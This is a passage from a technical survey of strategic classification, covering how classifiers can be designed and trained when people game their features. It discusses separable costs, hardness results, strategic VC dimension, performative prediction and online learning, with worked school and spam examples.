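
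These guesses matter a great deal because, with linear costs, they are also the classifier's weights. Algorithm 1 learned only the threshold from the reviews. The rule could catch spam because features that are costly for a spammer to give up, such as links and phone numbers, are also signs of spam. The method would do poorly in an application where the costly features are weak predictors of the label.

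For comparison, Hardt and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for the straight boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It had done well on this data in the earlier work, but it takes no account of gaming. They did not want to win merely by assuming that their own cost function was right, so they gave the simulated spammers a different one:

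c_true(x, x′) = (1 − ε) · max(0, α · (x′ − x)) + ε · ‖x′ − x‖².

Here ε is the share of squared distance in the cost, not the accuracy margin of Theorem 2.3. The researchers gave Algorithm 1 neither the squared distance nor the correct α, only a version of α with random noise added. In one set of tests, this version pointed about 23 degrees away from the true direction. They also varied the amount of gaming, measured by how far a spammer is willing to move in the direction of α.

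The squared distance also keeps the comparison meaningful. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, point out that purely linear costs are unstable in testing. If a rule's boundary does not line up exactly with the true costs, people can move in a direction that has zero cost until they cross it, so everyone is accepted. This would make the SVM useless, and Algorithm 1 as well whenever the designer's estimate of α was slightly off. The theorem assumes that she knows the costs exactly. With linear costs and no limits on the features, its guarantee does not hold if she makes even a small error in the direction of the costs.

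Hardt and colleagues report that Algorithm 1 beat the SVM even with a small amount of gaming and with substantial errors in the assumed costs. They present these results as curves and give no accuracy figures in the text, so the results show which method did better more clearly than by how much. They also simulated the gaming by computing the best response to each classifier, rather than observing real spammers rewrite reviews.

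They also tried a hybrid. If β stands for the weights of the trained SVM, the designer runs Algorithm 1 with the cost direction

(1 − γ) · α′ + γ · β,

where α′ is her noisy estimate of the costs and γ sets the influence of the SVM. At γ = 0 this is the original method. At γ = 1 the rule has the same weights as the SVM, and only its threshold differs, because Algorithm 1 moves it to allow for gaming. Hardt and colleagues tested five values of γ and found that hybrids were more accurate over a wide range of conditions. This makes sense, since the SVM's weights bring back information about which features predict spam. But the formal justification is weaker. The designer is now treating a good score from the SVM as something costly to obtain, whether or not it is.

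Levanon and Rosenfeld later reproduced the experiment. A linear classifier was right 81 per cent of the time without gaming and about 54 per cent with it, when guessing would give 50. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69 per cent when the true cost was almost purely linear, but dropped quickly to 50 per cent as the share of squared distance in the cost grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which trains on simulated responses, stayed at about 80 per cent once that share was 0.2 or more.

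Their method had the advantage of being given the simulated spammers' cost function, which Algorithm 1 could not have used because it accepts only separable costs. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim of robustness to significant modelling errors. In the reproduction, Algorithm 1 does slightly worse than a classifier that ignores gaming at the larger shares of squared distance. The two experiments may have allowed different amounts of gaming, which would explain some of the disagreement. In both sets of results, Algorithm 1 needs costs that are close to separable.

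### The objection that separable costs are unrealistic

Sundaram and colleagues object that separability has a consequence few real situations satisfy: between any two feature vectors, a move in at least one direction must be free. The proof takes two lines. If standing still is free, nobody's true features have a price above her credit for them, so c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) and c₂(x′) ≤ c₁(x′). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

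[c₂(x′) − c₁(x)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(x′)] ≤ 0.

The first bracket is the price minus the credit for moving from x to x′, and the second is the same difference for moving back. They cannot both be positive, so at least one of the moves has zero cost.

Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a pupil who averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature. She would surely have to work to appear as someone with the reverse averages, and that pupil would have to work to look like her. But a separable cost function must make one of these changes free. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, they moved this objection from an appendix into the main text and called the assumption "too restrictive and somewhat unrealistic".

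With a single score the consequence is harmless, because the only free moves are to lower scores and no applicant wants to look worse. It causes trouble when people can trade one feature for another. Suppose that costs are linear, that each mark in either subject costs 0.1, and that a mathematics department admits everyone who presents at least 95 in mathematics. Pupils can meet this requirement at the lowest cost by presenting 95 in mathematics and 0 in literature. Anyone whose two marks add up to more than 75 can do that at a cost of less than 2, including a pupil with 0 in mathematics and 80 in literature. If each increase were charged separately, with no credit for giving up marks elsewhere, the same requirement would admit only pupils with more than 75 in mathematics.

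The objection therefore concerns the property the method depends on. When costs are separable, everyone can be ranked by credit and Algorithm 1 only has to find the cutoff, but pupils with different strengths can't be ranked this way.

A designer who wrongly assumes linear costs may still get a usable rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that when each increase has its own cost, people facing a linear rule with no negative weights always have a best response that lowers none of their features. Suppose the school uses Algorithm 1 and publishes a minimum for the sum of the two marks. Raising the sum by 10 costs a pupil 1 under either kind of cost, provided she has room to improve, so the same pupils get in and the rule is as accurate as the school expected. But the school loses the chance to do better, because with separate costs it could have learned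 something about pupils' mathematics from a requirement in that subject alone.

Researchers still use separable costs to prove theorems. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) lists them among the known cases in which a designer can learn a good rule from a sample, along with manipulation graphs and certain costs based on distance. Applied tests more often measure cost by distance. Diana and colleagues assumed separable costs for their first algorithm, but in their experiments they used straight-line distance and gave each group a different manipulation budget. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* cites several papers from 2021 to 2025 that also use distance.

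Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that separable costs "do not capture everything". They extended their algorithm to people who can choose the lowest of several separable costs, but the extended algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of costs.

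## What becomes hard when costs are general

With separable costs, the designer only has to find one threshold, and she can learn it from a sample no matter how complicated the true labels are. More general costs can create two separate problems. First, there may be no fast way to find the best rule, even if the designer knows everyone's features and labels. Second, a sample may not be enough to tell which rule will do well on everyone else, even with unlimited computing power.

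### People with several ways to change

Hardt and colleagues extended Algorithm 1, their method for a single separable cost, to people who can choose among k separable costs and always take the lowest. Suppose a school looks at marks in mathematics and literature, and each pupil can hire one of two tutors. The first charges 1 per mark in mathematics and 0.2 per mark in literature, and the second charges the reverse. Each tutor's rates give every pair of marks a price, so marks of 10 and 10, for example, have a price of 12 with either tutor.

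Whatever rule the school publishes, who gets in depends only on the lowest accepted price on each of the two tutors' lists. A pupil gets in if her own marks are priced less than 2 below that lowest price on at least one list. The school therefore loses nothing by publishing a rule that sets a minimum price for each list and accepts only marks that meet both.

Suppose both minimums are 12. A pupil with 9 in mathematics and 7 in literature can reach 10 and 10 by paying the first tutor 1.6, so she gets in. A pupil with 8 in each subject has the same total, but either tutor would charge her 2.4 to reach the minimum, so she keeps her marks and the school rejects her.

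Algorithm 2 searches for the best set of minimums by taking one candidate threshold per cost from each of the m people in the sample, adding an infinite threshold for each cost, and trying every combination. With k costs, there are (m + 1)ᵏ combinations, and Hardt and colleagues give the running time as order mᵏ. For 1,000 people, two costs give about a million combinations, three about a billion, and five about 10¹⁵. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k.

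The printed algorithm wrongly predicts that a person gets in only if she is close enough on every price list. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that one list is enough. Even the corrected algorithm can make wrong predictions. If the two tutors charged identical prices, it would rate minimums of 7 and 100 as highly as a single minimum of 7, although a person needs 100 to pass the combined rule. A designer who uses the method should check each candidate rule by computing the sample's best responses to it.

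Any cost function on a finite population is a minimum of this kind if k is large enough. To construct it, use one piece for every ordered pair of feature vectors w and z. The value of that piece is the true cost of going from w to z, plus a penalty D if the person did not start at w and another D if she does not end at z. If D is at least as large as the highest true cost, the minimum over all the pieces equals the true cost of every move.

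This is useful mainly as a theoretical point. Twenty feature vectors give 400 pieces, and it would be far easier to try all the million or so classifiers of 20 vectors than the 1,001⁴⁰⁰ combinations, which is infeasible. A metric cost may need fewer pieces. If everyone is within a distance ε of some landmark, the designer can approximate the cost of each move by the cost of going through two landmarks. This overstates each cost by at most 4ε, and the number of pieces depends only on the number of landmarks. Hardt and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could keep k out of the exponent, and suspected that none could.

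### A population that encodes a logic puzzle

They proved that, for general costs, finding the best rule can be computationally hard even when the designer knows every label. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a finite population X in which every member is equally common and the cost is a metric. For any constant η > 0, computing the strategic optimum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist.

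The proof starts from one of these puzzles, called 3SAT. It has m clauses with three options each, such as "A, or B, or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. Such a choice exists exactly when one can pick an option from each clause so that no two picks contradict each other, as A and "not A" would.

Hardt and colleagues turn the puzzle into a population made up of four kinds of group, where K is a large number:

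| Group | True label | Members of each group | Groups at distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option: one for each option in each clause | unqualified | K(m − 1 − 1/m) | compatible pairs that include it |
| Clause pair: one for every two clauses | qualified | 2K | compatible pairs from those clauses; the blocker |
| Compatible pair: one for every two options from different clauses that do not contradict | unqualified | 1 | its clause pair; its two options |
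| Blocker: a single group | unqualified | Km(m − 1) | every clause pair |

All other pairs of groups are 2.5 apart, so people move only between groups at distance 1.5. These distances form a metric because two short moves add up to 3, which is longer than any direct move.

Rejecting everyone misclassifies only the clause pairs. The designer cannot fix this by accepting a clause pair directly, because the blocker, which has as many members as all the clause pairs together, would move there. She has to accept compatible pairs that the clause pairs can reach. But each compatible pair she accepts also allows its two options, which are unqualified, to be accepted.

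With three clauses, letting in all three clause pairs gains 6K correct decisions. Each option group has 5K/3 members. If the accepted pairs use just one option from each clause, three option groups get in and the designer loses 5K, so her net gain is K, less the three members of the accepted pairs. If they use a fourth option, she loses about 6.7K and does worse than if she rejected everyone. Letting in only one or two clause pairs also loses more than it gains. She can therefore beat "reject everyone" only by finding one option per clause with no contradictions, which is a solution to the puzzle.

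The proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within a fixed margin of the optimum, such as one percentage point, because the gain from solving the puzzle shrinks as clauses are added. The gain is about 1 person in 27 in the three-clause population, but about 1 in 50,000 with 100 clauses. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and particular metrics can be easy. In the school example, if lowering a score cost as much as raising it, the cost would be a metric, and a bar of 7 would still classify everyone correctly.

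A designer can simplify the problem by considering only linear rules, but it can still be hard. Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard even without gaming. Sundaram and colleagues therefore studied samples that some linear rule classifies perfectly after everyone has responded. The designer can find such a rule in polynomial time if everyone has the same stakes and the same measure of distance, or if every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified person does. But if the stakes can take any values, including negative ones for people who prefer rejection, the search is NP-hard even when the cost is squared distance. Sundaram and colleagues proved this for methods that minimise training error and did not rule out a fast method of another kind.

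### Measuring how much data a designer needs

Learning theory measures the complexity of a class of rules by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people for whom the rules can produce every combination of outcomes. Rules that set a bar on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no bar accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from a sample of some fixed size exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, as with a Rademacher complexity of 1, a good fit to the sample may be no evidence that a rule will work on new people.

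The strategic VC dimension of Sundaram and colleagues is the same count taken after people have responded. If it equals v, a sample of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough for the rule with the fewest training errors after responses to come within ε of the best rule in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This number is at most 1 when costs are separable and everyone wants to be accepted. For linear rules on d features, Sundaram and colleagues showed that it equals d + 1 minus the number of independent zero-cost directions when everyone shares a cost given by a semi-norm, a measure of length that can be zero in some directions. Linear rules have an ordinary VC dimension of d + 1, so gaming does not increase the need for data, and zero-cost directions reduce it. With 15 features the value is 16, or 11 if people can change five of the features at no cost. This holds for any bounded range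 of stakes, including the cases where finding a rule is NP-hard, so the difficulty in those cases is purely computational.

The result fails when each person has her own measure of distance. The strategic VC dimension of linear rules can then be infinite, even with two features and equal stakes. The proof places n people at almost the same point and marks a spot on a circle around them for each of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of acceptance and rejection. Each person can reach the spots for the patterns in which she is accepted. A straight line can separate any one spot from the others, and a rule that accepts only that spot's side of the line produces its pattern.

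### A simple class that becomes complex

People's responses can make a class of rules much more complex even when everyone faces the same costs. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* constructs a class of rules on a single score whose VC dimension is 1 before people respond and infinite afterwards, although everyone can move the same distance. Zhang and Conitzer had found a similar jump in complexity, but in their example people differ in how they can move.

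A small version has two people, with scores of 1⅓ and 2⅓. Changing a score costs 6 per point in either direction, so with stakes of 2 people move less than a third of a point. The designer may choose any of four rules, each of which accepts only the exact scores listed:

| Accepted scores | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| none | rejected | rejected |
| 1.1 | accepted | rejected |
| 2.01 | rejected | accepted |
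| 1.11 and 2.11 | accepted | accepted |

If nobody moved, the class would have VC dimension 1, because no score is accepted by more than one rule. For two scores to receive every combination of outcomes, one rule would have to accept both and another would have to accept only the first, so two rules would accept the first score. Once people can move, the four rules produce all four combinations for the two people in the table, and the dimension rises to 2.

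The same pattern works for any number of people. The digits after the decimal point show which people a rule is meant to let in, so the rule for the first and third of three people accepts 1.101 and 3.101. Because of these digits, no two rules accept the same score, but a person who can move almost a third of a point can still reach an accepted score under any rule meant to let her in. With 20 people there are about a million rules, and one of them will match any set of labels those people have.

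The full theorem gives a single class of this kind whose dimension becomes infinite no matter how short a distance people can move. Responses smooth out hard labellings when costs are separable, but with distance costs they can also make an easy class impossible to learn. But the example depends on very peculiar rules. If the designer used ordinary thresholds on the same scores, responses would only lower each effective threshold slightly, and the dimension would stay at 1.

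### When each person has few options

In a manipulation graph, arrows show which feature vectors people can reach, and limiting the number of arrows from each vector limits this kind of growth. Cohen and colleagues studied graphs with at most q arrows from any vector. If a class has VC dimension d, its dimension after people respond is at most of order d · log(qd), and for some classes it is at least d · log q. Any class that is learnable without gaming is therefore still learnable on such a graph, and doubling q adds only about d to this upper bound.

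The example for the lower bound also uses a code. Suppose two people have four arrows each, leading to separate destinations numbered 1 to 4, and each number has its own two-digit binary code. Rule j accepts the first person's destination j if the first digit of j's code is 1, and the second person's destination j if the second digit is 1. The four rules then produce all four outcome patterns. With three people, each would need eight arrows, and with ten, each would need 1,024. In the example with decimal scores, everyone can reach infinitely many scores, so the code can be any length.

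To use this result, the designer only needs to know which arrows leave the people in her sample. Cohen and colleagues also consider a designer who doesn't know these arrows but has a finite list of candidate graphs that includes the true one. She sees each person's true features before publishing a rule for that person, and the presented features afterwards. During training, she accepts every vector except the person's own. The person then moves to a randomly chosen vector within their reach, which reveals one of their arrows.

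The designer then looks for a graph and a rule that together fit everything she has seen. Many graphs may fit, because a graph with too many arrows is consistent with any observed move. Among the pairs that fit, she chooses the one whose graph has the fewest arrows from the people in the sample. If some rule in her class makes no errors under the true graph, the extra data she needs grows in proportion to q and to the logarithm of the number of candidate graphs. Some dependence on that logarithm is unavoidable. The training method is hard to use in practice, because a bank would have to approve nearly every possible application to see how one customer changes hers.

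### Counting manipulation as an error

Lechner and Urner changed what the designer tries to minimise. Their strategic loss counts a person as an error in either of two cases:

- the rule gives the wrong answer on her true features;
- the rule rejects her true features, but she can reach features that it accepts.

In the second case she counts as an error whether or not she is qualified. The strategic loss is never lower than the error rate after best responses, so a rule with a low strategic loss is also accurate under gaming. The reverse need not be true. In the school example with scores from 0 to 10, a bar of 7 makes no errors after responses, but its strategic loss is 20 per cent because applicants between 5 and 7 have to raise their scores. A bar of 5 also has a loss of 20 per cent, because unqualified applicants between 3 and 5 can raise their scores enough to pass. Every bar from 5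 to 7 has the same loss.

The tie arises because scores are spread evenly. If more applicants had scores between 3 and 5 than between 5 and 7, the strategic loss would be lower with a bar of 7 than with a bar of 5, and if fewer did, it would be lower with a bar of 5. Lechner and Urner consider this an advantage, since a designer who looks only at accuracy will choose 7 however many qualified applicants have to change their scores and however few unqualified ones are kept out. Whether it is an advantage depends on how bad it is to make a qualified person manipulate. The strategic loss counts that the same as a wrong decision, even if the person's manipulation cost is close to zero.

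It also makes more classes learnable. Every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under the strategic loss, whatever the manipulation graph, whereas Zhang and Conitzer had shown that some such classes are not learnable when the goal is accuracy after people respond. Part of the reason is that a qualified person's loss depends only on whether the rule accepts her true features, so the designer no longer has to track how qualified people might get in. Lechner and Urner obtained the result by adapting a proof that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro published in 2019 for classifiers under attack.

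To get this guarantee, the designer may have to publish a rule from outside the class she started with. For some classes with a VC dimension of 1, no method that always outputs a rule from the class will succeed. The benchmark is also the lowest strategic loss in the class, which may be high even when some rule in the class would be perfectly accurate after agents respond. Cohen and colleagues use "strategic loss" differently, to mean the ordinary error rate after responses, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Lechner and Urner.

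### Rules and costs that a formula can describe

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* keeps the ordinary error rate but restricts the rules and costs. A single formula with a fixed number p of adjustable constants must describe all the rules in the class, and another formula must describe which vectors each person can reach. The formulas may use addition, multiplication, comparisons, exponentials and logical terms such as "and", "not" and "there exists". For example, linear rules on d features qualify with p = d + 1, because each compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

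Under these conditions, the class is still learnable after people respond. A person with features x gets in exactly when

there exists an x′ that x can reach and that the rule accepts.

This is again a formula of the permitted kind, with the same p constants. A theorem from mathematical logic limits the number of outcome patterns such a formula can produce on n people to at most a constant times nᵖ. Since 2ⁿ eventually exceeds this bound, the VC dimension must be finite. The dimension of the class with decimal codes becomes infinite, so that class cannot satisfy the conditions.

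The conditions cover most of the rules and costs that researchers use, including decision trees, many neural networks and the common measures of distance. Reach may differ between people, as long as one formula describes everyone's reach. In one of the paper's examples, the second feature stands for a person's resources and sets how far she can move. The theorem does not cover Sundaram and colleagues' construction, which gives each person their own distance, because the shapes it needs become more complicated as the number of people grows.

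For the most general version, the paper proves that a large enough sample exists, but the required size is unknown because the bound contains an unknown constant. The paper gives explicit bounds when the formulas use only polynomials and no quantifiers ("there exists" or "for all"). The dimension after responses is then at most of order p² · d · log D, where D measures the length and degree of the formulas. It also gives explicit bounds for formulas with exponentials if the only quantifiers are "there exists" at the start, though the paper describes these bounds as probably far from the best possible. The theory does not cover patterns of reach that oscillate forever, like a sine wave. The theorems also address only how much data is needed and do not provide a fast way to find the best rule.

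## Training in practice: gradients, retraining and repeated rounds

Practitioners usually train a classifier by gradient descent, which starts from a rough rule and repeatedly adjusts its weights to lower the error on the sample. It is not guaranteed to find the best rule when that problem is computationally hard, but it handles many features and does not need separable costs. To counter gaming, a designer who has clean data and knows the costs can simulate people's responses while she trains. Otherwise, she can retrain on the features people present or adjust her rule after each person she judges.

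### Training through the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld call their method strategic empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest total loss on the sample. Their method moves each person in the sample to her best response before it computes the loss:

minimise over f the sum of L(f, Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The rule f determines what features each person ends up with, then classifies her on those features. L is a smooth substitute for the number of errors. Gradient descent cannot minimize that number directly because it changes only when the decision about someone flips, so its gradient is almost always zero.

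The best response also jumps, so smoothing the loss is not enough. In the school example, an unqualified applicant with a score of 4 presents a 5 if the bar is 5 and a 5.5 if the bar is 5.5. She meets the bar exactly both times, so the loss is the same and its gradient is zero. Once the bar reaches 6, she gives up and presents her 4. The gradient at 5.5 does not reflect that raising the bar another half point would keep her out.

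Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore smooth the applicant's own decision. Instead of an outcome that jumps from −1 to +1 at the bar, the simulated applicant receives

σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1),

where z is her distance above the bar. This curve rises gradually from −1 to +1, and it is steeper when τ is smaller. The applicant now gains something by getting closer to the bar even if she doesn't reach it, so her position relative to the bar changes gradually as the bar moves, and the loss has a usable gradient.

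They chose this curve because it is the sum of a convex part, which bends upward, and a concave part, which bends downward. To find the applicant's response, the algorithm replaces the convex part with a straight line that touches it at the current guess. The resulting problem has no false peaks, so a standard solver can handle it. The algorithm then draws a new line at the solution and repeats until the answer stops changing. Solvers of this kind can also compute how the solution would change if the rule's weights changed, which gradient descent needs.

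The method requires a convex cost and a classifier that is linear in the features people can change. Other features can enter through a neural network. One experiment used firms' financial data over up to 14 periods. Firms could alter only their figures for the last period, and a network summarised their history. The method beat the same kind of network trained without accounting for gaming by roughly 15 per cent. Levanon and Rosenfeld also ran tests with squared-distance costs. The method's accuracy came close to that of an ordinary classifier when nobody games, on every dataset and at all three levels of gaming they tried.

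All these tests simulated people's responses with the cost function used in training, and with a steeper version of the same curve. A designer whose model of the response is wrong may do much worse. In a test on artificial data, people could move only along a curved line. A version of the method that assumed they could move freely was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a classifier that ignored gaming. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when the method first learned the shape of the line from the data. A designer who is unsure only about the size of the costs can train against the worst case in a range of possible costs.

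### Neural networks that people can game directly

Geary and colleagues drop the requirement that the classifier be linear. The region that a neural network accepts can have almost any shape, so no formula gives the nearest accepted point. A common shortcut is to assume that people maximise the network's raw score minus their costs, which treats every increase in score as a benefit. With a linear classifier and squared-distance costs, this shortcut moves everybody by the same amount in the same direction. Some simulated people go further past the boundary than they need to, and others stop short of a boundary that they could have crossed.

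Geary and colleagues keep the agent's true objective of getting accepted at the lowest cost. They add separate penalties for being rejected and for spending more than 2. One search changes the simulated person's features to lower the total of costs and penalties, while a second raises the penalty on any condition that is still violated. In a test with a linear classifier, this method reproduced the exact best response. With a neural network, it may find only a local optimum.

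Nobody can compute the true best response to a network, but the approximations can still be ranked. Both methods move a person only if they can get her accepted for less than 2, so everyone they move across the boundary could really have gamed the classifier. The method that finds more of these people is therefore closer to the true best response. The penalty method found more than the raw-score shortcut on all nine datasets for linear classifiers and on eight of the nine for neural networks. On Give Me Some Credit, a public set of loan records, it found that 20.9 per cent of people could game the network, compared with 5.0 per cent for the shortcut.

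During training, a change in the rule's weights θ affects the loss in two ways:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂Δ) · (∂Δ/∂θ).

The term ∂L/∂θ treats the presented features as fixed. The product after it accounts for how people would change those features in response to the new weights. Geary and colleagues derive this product from the conditions that a lowest-cost response must satisfy, then compare four ways of training a small network. The first ignores gaming. The second and third simulate people's responses at each step, one with the raw-score shortcut and the other with the penalty method, but treat those responses as fixed when adjusting the weights. The fourth uses the penalty method with the full gradient.

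| Dataset | Ignores gaming | Fixed responses, raw score | Fixed responses, penalty method | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Credit card default | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Employee | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
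| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Statlog | 71.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Water quality | 60.1% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 62.3% |

The full gradient has the highest accuracy after simulated gaming on six datasets, ties on one and loses on two, so Geary and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as consistently better. Its lead over the next best method is larger than the error bars only on churn, Give Me Some Credit and Houses. On Mobile c36 it is more than 21 points behind a method that leaves out part of the gradient. One possible reason is that the full gradient is itself approximate, because the algorithm cuts short the search for each response to save time.

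In the raw-score column, training against this poor approximation of the best response did worse than ignoring gaming on six of the nine datasets, although the difference was tiny on two of them. The experiments treat every feature as changeable and set the costs so that about half of the cases could game a linear classifier. One of the datasets describes water samples, which cannot respond to a classifier, so the results compare algorithms but provide little evidence about how people behave.

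### Retraining on what people present

A designer who does not know the costs cannot simulate responses, but she can publish a rule, collect the features people present under it and their true labels, train a new rule on these data, and repeat. Like training methods that treat simulated responses as fixed, this procedure does not account for how the new rule will change what people present next.

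Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out when this process works. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it is meant to predict, as when a traffic forecast leads drivers to take another road. Let D(θ) be the distribution of features and labels after people have responded to a rule with weights θ. Two definitions follow:

- A rule is performatively optimal if its average loss on D(θ), the data it brings about itself, is as low as any rule achieves on its own data.
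- A rule is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower average loss on D(θ), so that retraining gives the designer no reason to change it.

In strategic classification, a performatively optimal rule is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A stable rule is more like a Nash equilibrium, because the rule and the features people present are best replies to each other.

In the school example, suppose the school can set its bar only at whole and half points. It starts with a bar of 5, which was perfect on clean data, then retrains on the scores applicants present.

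| Published bar | Error after people respond | True scores of those who climb to the bar | Best bar on the presented scores | Error that bar would make on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 3 to 5, all unqualified | 5.5 | 5% |
| 5.5 | 15% | 3.5 to 5.5, a quarter qualified | 6 | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 4 to 6, half qualified | 6 | 10% |

After the first round, a bar of 5.5 would exclude everyone who climbed to 5 but also reject the qualified applicants between 5 and 5.5, so the school expects an error of 5 per cent. But when it publishes 5.5, applicants above 3.5 climb to the new bar and the error is 15 per cent. A second round of retraining raises the bar to 6, where it stays. This assumes that the school keeps its bar when there is a tie, because some lower bars do equally well on the data from that round.

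The bar of 6 is stable, and its error on the data is what the school expects, but a bar of 7 would make no errors. The school cannot discover this from scores presented under a bar of 6. On those scores, a bar of 7 appears to misclassify 20 per cent of applicants, because many qualified people have a 6 or slightly more, and the data do not show that they would have raised their scores to 7 if the school had required it.

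Retraining can also undo a good rule. If the school publishes a bar of 7, nobody presents a score between 5 and 7, so any bar in that gap fits the data perfectly. A support vector machine would put the bar in the middle, at 6, and the error would rise from 0 to 10 per cent. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) states more generally that optimal rules are usually not stable and that stable rules are usually not optimal.

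Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a good rule under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or the data. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. Finally, people must respond mildly, so that changing the weights by one unit shifts the presented data by at most ε on average. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to a single stable rule by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is one half, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

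Under strong convexity, the weights of any stable rule and any optimal rule differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable rule is therefore nearly as good as an optimal one when people respond very little. These results require the overall response to be mild, but the designer doesn't need to know anyone's cost function. With finite samples, though, the proof requires a number of people in each round that grows exponentially with the number of features.

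If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a forecast of heavy traffic keeps every driver off a road and a forecast of light traffic brings them all back. A forecaster who retrains on the previous day's traffic will alternate between the two forecasts forever. In the school example, the response is fairly mild, since raising the bar from 5 to 5.1 shifts presented scores by only about 0.04 points on average. But the school's loss is a count of errors, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so the theorem does not rule out the school ending up at a bar of 6.

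Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrains a credit-scoring rule. They used records of 18,357 people and allowed three of the ten features to change, including the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people could change their features only a little and diverged when they could change them a lot. A variant that takes only one gradient step per round also settled in some cases where its theorem gave no guarantee, so the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. The simulated borrowers followed the raw-score shortcut, shifting their features by the same amount whether or not this affected the lender's decision. Applicants who change their features just enough to be accepted, like those in the school example, produce less orderly data.

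A designer who wants the optimum has to learn how the data would change under rules she has not yet published. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that she can do this by trial and error, publishing slightly different rules and comparing their results. But this search may stop at a poor rule unless the loss, measured after agents respond, has a convenient property such as convexity.

### Learning from one person at a time

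In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) found conditions under which trial and error succeeds. In each round the designer publishes a linear rule and one person arrives. The designer sees only the features this person presents and, after the decision, the true label. She never learns the person's true features or cost function, and both can differ from one person to the next. The people need not come from a fixed population, and an adversary could have chosen the whole sequence in advance.

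Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret. If the designer publishes β₁, β₂ and so on up to βₙ, and x̂ₜ(β) stands for what person t would present under a rule β, then the regret is

Σₜ loss(βₜ, x̂ₜ(βₜ), yₜ) − min over β of Σₜ loss(β, x̂ₜ(β), yₜ).

Stackelberg regret compares the rules used with the best single rule, taking into account how people would have responded to that rule. Ordinary regret ignores this change in their responses. Suppose a school has used a bar of 5. On the scores it has seen, a bar slightly above 5 would have made almost no errors. By ordinary regret, the school should have published that bar, although the same applicants would have raised their scores slightly to clear it. Stackelberg regret compares the school's results with those of a bar of 7, which would have worked even after applicants responded.

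The method requires the loss to be convex after people respond, so that a downhill search cannot get stuck. Dong and colleagues prove this for the losses used in logistic regression and support vector machines. They assume that only unqualified people game, and that people maximise their raw score minus a convex cost that more than doubles when the size of the change doubles. Squared distance meets this condition, but the school example's cost of 1 per point does not. If each extra point of score has a fixed value and a fixed cost, a person will either change nothing or raise their score without limit.

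When a qualified person arrives, the presented features are the true ones, so the designer can compute the gradient directly. When an unqualified person arrives, the designer knows only the loss of her published rule. She therefore adds a small random nudge to every rule she publishes. If a nudge of size δ in direction S led to a loss of c, and there are d features, her estimate of the gradient is (d/δ) · c · S. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many nudges is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss.

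The expected Stackelberg regret over n rounds is at most of order √d · n^(3/4) if a constant share of people game, and of order √n if nobody does. To cut the average regret per person to a tenth, the designer may therefore need 10,000 times as many people in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. The regret is calculated from the smooth training loss, not the number of wrong decisions.

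Dong and colleagues assume that qualified people do not game because, in their view, a spam filter should not depend on honest senders disguising their emails too. Under this assumption, no bar in the school example would have an error below 20 per cent, because the bar at 7 gives a perfect result only if qualified applicants game to reach it.

### Counting mistakes on a known graph

Ahmadi and colleagues count wrong decisions directly. Their designer knows the manipulation graph and has a finite list H of candidate rules. In the simplest case, one of these rules would make no mistakes if she published it throughout. Without gaming, the standard approach is to publish the majority vote of the rules that have not yet erred. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a designer who starts with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes.

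When people can move, this approach may fail in every round. Suppose the graph is a star, with one feature vector at the centre linked in both directions to Δ outer vectors, and each candidate rule accepts only a different outer vector. With three or more rules, the majority vote rejects everything, so a qualified person at the centre stays there and is wrongly rejected. Under any one of the candidate rules, she would have moved to the outer vector it accepts and been accepted. The mistake therefore eliminates none of the rules, and the unchanged majority vote also rejects the next qualified person at the centre.

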